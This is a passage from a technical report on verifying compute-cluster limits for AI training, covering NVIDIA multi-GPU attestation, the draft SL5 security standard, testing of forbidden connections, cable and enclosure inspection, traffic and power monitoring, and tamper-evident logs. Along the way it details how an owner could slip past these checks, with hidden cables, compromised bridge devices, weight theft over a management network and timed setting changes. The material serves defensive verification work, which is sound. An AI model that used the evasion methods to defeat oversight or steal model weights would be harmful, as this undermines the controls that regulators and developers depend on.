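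The online revocation check would also need to change, because an owner subject to a limit could block the reply. The guarantee processor would have to treat a missing reply as a failure or rely on a local table that expires.

Researchers have recovered attestation keys from some processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a report with whatever measurements the verifier expects, so a valid signature is good evidence only while the key stays inside the device. A key stolen from A4 cannot be used to sign for A3, but a method that works on one chip will probably work on others of the same design. If someone publishes such a method, inspectors should doubt reports from every chip of that design until the maker has fixed the flaw and issued new keys. Until then, they would need physical evidence that nobody has had access to the chips.

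### NVIDIA's check of GPUs and switches

A cluster needs a check that covers a group of devices and the connections between them. NVIDIA has such a check for Protected PCIe, its mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. Each server's four NVLink switches need checking too, because they handle unencrypted data. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the verification tool explains that the data is left unencrypted because encrypted traffic would have to pass through each GPU's copy engines, which would slow some jobs down.

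NVIDIA's *Architecture* divides the check into 16 steps. In outline:

1. The user starts the tool and chooses whether to verify the evidence locally or through NVIDIA's remote service.
2. The tool counts the GPUs and switches, and confirms that each one has the right security settings.
3. It collects and verifies attestation evidence from the GPUs.
4. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
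5. If the switches pass, it checks the topology, meaning that the devices are connected in the expected arrangement.
6. It sets the GPUs to the ready state and displays the results.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run of the attestation tool. The tool generates one challenge for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. Both groups pass their preliminary checks and attestation, and the topology check also passes. The policy that defines a pass is built into the tool, and users cannot change it.

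Using one challenge for eight GPUs is safe if the verifier also confirms that the reports come from eight different keys. Otherwise, a genuine GPU could answer twice, once for itself and once for a device that would have failed the check.

NVIDIA has since deprecated this version of the tool. In the newer one, the user can supply the switch evidence in a file instead of having the tool collect it from the switches. The verifier then needs to confirm that the file contains a recent challenge, because an old file could describe a configuration that no longer exists.

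The check covers device identity, firmware and settings. Encrypted cluster formation would also need an outside body to approve the group and NVLink session keys to compare with a list of permitted senders, and this setup has neither. The topology check partly serves the purpose of a graph hash, but it recognises only one arrangement because NVIDIA supports no other in this mode.

The check also relies on the user's cooperation. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* tells users to run the tool with full administrator rights, which the tool needs to set the ready state. A tenant trying to exceed a limit could misuse those rights.

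Similar checks could cover more of the network. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation support in three generations of network cards, ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9, and in the NVLink 6 switch chip. The number of requests should be manageable, since Intel's attestation service accepts up to eight NVIDIA GPUs per request, so 1,024 GPUs would need 128 requests. But Intel warns that checking the GPUs alone does not give complete protection, and recommends a composite check that also covers the host's protected environment.

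### Authentication that does not rely on the host

In Protected PCIe mode, a program on the host processor collects the evidence and decides whether the devices pass. The GPUs do not check one another, so if someone compromises the protected environment on the host, the GPUs could exchange data with a device that never passed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft, sets stricter requirements. It describes how a developer could protect its most valuable models from the most capable states, in an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from RAND.

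The draft requires accelerators with direct access to such models to authenticate each other before they exchange data, "without host-mediated trust". Each accelerator must keep its keys where the host cannot read them, be able to prove its identity and firmware to a remote party, and encrypt everything it sends over links such as NVLink and UALink. In the eight-device example, A4 would verify A1's report itself, and replacing the servers' software would not change the result.

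Current chips do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the host processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. They urge developers to approach chipmakers while new chips are still in early design, because such features take years to develop.

Under the SL5 standard, the developer runs the checks, so it could approve a larger cluster for itself. But the same hardware feature would help enforce a limit on the developer, because the developer usually controls the host.

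### Testing the refusals

In a controlled cluster, engineers have to test that forbidden connections fail, in addition to the usual test that permitted ones work. A complete test of the eight-device example takes 56 connection attempts, of which 25 must work and 31 must fail.

An attempt to send data from A1 to B3 can fail for reasons other than the rule, such as an unplugged cable. The test then appears to succeed without having tested the rule. The tester should therefore confirm that the packets arrived and that B3 could not decrypt them, for example by reading B3's count of rejected packets.

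Testers should also feed the devices bad inputs, each designed to fail at a particular point:

- a certificate that has expired, has one altered bit or has an old serial number
- a graph with the extra pair (B1, A4), loaded on only one device
- a session key sent from B2 to A1
- a genuine key delivery recorded the day before
- a power cut at A4 in the middle of a job, after which its links must stay closed until it has a new key

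Another test needs a specially modified device. The tester uses B1's copy of A4's sender key to send A1 a message in A4's name. A1 will reject the message only if A4 has a separate key for B1.

New hardware needs similar tests. Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that the chips reject unsigned firmware and that their attestation reports are valid.

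In a large cluster, testers may prefer to test a random sample of the forbidden pairs. Suppose 1,024 accelerators form eight groups of 128, and devices may communicate only within their own group. The graph permits 130,048 pairs and forbids the other 917,504. If a fault affects a fraction f of the forbidden pairs, n random tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of finding it. The table gives the results for 3,000 tests.

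| Faulty pairs | Share of undeclared pairs | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 9,175 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 918 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 92 | 0.01% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

Random tests are therefore good at finding widespread faults, such as a bug in how the devices read the graph, but they have almost no chance of finding a single bad pair.

Testing every forbidden pair may be practical because the devices can work in parallel. Each of the 1,024 accelerators has 896 forbidden receivers, so at one second per test, all the tests would take about 15 minutes. For 16,000 accelerators in groups of 128, they would take a little under four and a half hours.

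Gu and colleagues ran this kind of exhaustive test on a different type of barrier. An H100 in confidential computing mode should hide most of its control registers from the host. The researchers read all 4.2 million positions and found 1,042 that still returned a value. NVIDIA leaves some registers open for managing the GPU but does not publish what the exposed ones do. A sample of 3,000 random reads would have had only about a 53 per cent chance of finding any of them.

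Even a complete test is weak evidence against sabotage, because an attacker who has modified a device can make it refuse every forbidden connection until testing ends.

After each repair, testers only need to test the pairs that include the replacement device. When the spare A5 replaces A3, these are the 14 pairs between A5 and the seven remaining devices. Six must work and eight must fail. If somebody reconnects A3, it should fail to communicate with any of those devices.

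### Connections that the checks cannot find

If every check passes and every forbidden connection fails, the known devices probably hold the right keys and follow the declared graph. These results don't show whether the devices have other, undeclared connections.

| Undeclared path | Why the checks still pass | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A cable from a port that bypasses the interlock | The cable does not change the firmware or the keys | Inspecting the cables, or comparing traffic counts |
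| A bridge made of one compromised device in each group | Both devices have valid keys and can send false reports | Inspecting the enclosures, or comparing power use |
| Storage that two groups share | Saving and loading files is part of normal work | Adding the storage servers to the graph, and logging transfers |
| The management network | Technicians need it to run the servers | Limiting its speed and counting its traffic |

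An undeclared cable is a problem because attestation covers only the devices the verifier queries. It can confirm that A4 is running the right firmware, but the hashes will be the same whether or not somebody has added a network card to A4's server. A topology check can find changes only in the links it examines.

The storage network could connect groups that have no direct link. If groups A and B can each load files the other has saved, the eight devices form a single two-way group, regardless of what the declared graph contains.

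A management network running at one gigabit per second would be too slow for ordinary joint training, but a thief could use it to copy Llama 3's 810 gigabytes of weights in about 1.8 hours. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore put a hardware limit on the speed of every outgoing connection from the area that holds the weights. They expect the limit to work even if nobody notices the attempted theft, provided that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

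### Inspecting cables and enclosures

Inspectors can look for undeclared cables by comparing the installation with a plan. A GB200 NVL72 rack, for example, should have 72 ports in use for GPU traffic to other racks, and inspectors would need an explanation for any more. They also have to trace the storage and management cables and look for wireless equipment. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from its secure areas.

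A cable plan shows which connections are possible, but not which ones the devices use. When all the accelerators connect to the same switches, the cables allow every pair to communicate, and only the keys separate the groups. An inspector therefore needs to check both the cables and the keys.

Someone could also add a cable after the inspectors leave, though seals and cameras make this harder to hide. Thiergart and colleagues require hardened conduit and alarms for connections that leave a secure area, even when the traffic is encrypted. They also ask that inspectors check critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These might find an extra chip or connection inside a server that looks normal from the outside.

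Inspecting a random sample of secure enclosures is a good way to detect large-scale tampering. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 enclosures and inspectors examine 200. If the owner has opened 50, the inspectors have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming they can recognise the damage. But bridging two groups takes only two compromised devices, and the inspectors would have a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of those.

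Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that somebody can investigate if one is missing. Each signal would need a signature and a fresh challenge, or an attacker could replay an old one.

Missing signals would be common in a large cluster because hardware fails often. Inspectors should therefore track every device that leaves the cluster as broken and examine its enclosure before letting it return.

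### Measuring traffic and power

Traffic counts can reveal data leaving by another route. If A4's interlock counts two terabytes sent to B1 in a day, B1's interlock should count about the same amount received. The accelerator may also keep its own performance counters, which Petrie and Aarne list as a possible source of data on link use. If A4's counters show 60 terabytes leaving the chip and the interlock has passed only 50, the other 10 may have gone through an undeclared port. The owner might be able to falsify the accelerator's counters, so matching numbers are weaker evidence than a mismatch.

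Petrie and Aarne think power use is hard to falsify without physically changing the hardware. It may show what kind of work an accelerator is doing, and inspectors can compare it with other measurements. For example, an accelerator whose owner says it is idle should not draw nearly 1,200 watts.

Power use might also show that two groups of accelerators are working together. Accelerators that average their gradients at every step often have to wait for one another, so their power use may fall at the same moments. If these dips kept coinciding in groups A and B, which should be doing separate work, inspectors would have a reason to look for a hidden connection, though the dips alone wouldn't prove that one exists. This check would work less well against methods such as DiLoCo, in which the groups exchange data less often and may continue training while they do.

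Each of these measurements can be unusual for innocent reasons, and an attacker might falsify any one of them. Petrie and Aarne recommend using several independent sources because falsifying all of them consistently is much harder.

### Repeated checks and logs

An attestation report describes a device at one moment, so somebody could change a setting after one check and restore it before the next. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for continuous verification.

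Checks at unpredictable times are harder to avoid. If an attacker weakens A4's settings for six minutes in every hour, a check at a random moment has a 10 per cent chance of finding the change, and 24 such checks together have a 92 per cent chance. If changing the settings requires a restart, the guarantee processor can make the attack harder by erasing its session keys at every restart, so that A4 must pass the whole acceptance procedure again before sending anything.

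The results should be kept in a tamper-evident log, where each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. The owner could still rewrite all the later entries to match, so an outside party should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. For someone to check a cluster's history, the log would need to record each certificate and graph hash, every key that a device loaded or rejected, the number of failed tags and the attestation results. It should identify keys by number and never contain the keys themselves.

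Logs can also cover the computation. Petrie and Aarne describe hardware that copies the accelerator's memory at random times and securely stores a hash of each copy. During an audit, the developer hands over the full copies and the code and data that explain how the memory changed between them. In a cluster, auditors could also compare copies from different accelerators. If A1's memory contained results that could not have come from its own computation or any recorded message, the data must have arrived by another route. Such an audit reveals the model and the training method, so it would be more suitable for a regulator that the developer trusts with its secrets than for a rival state.
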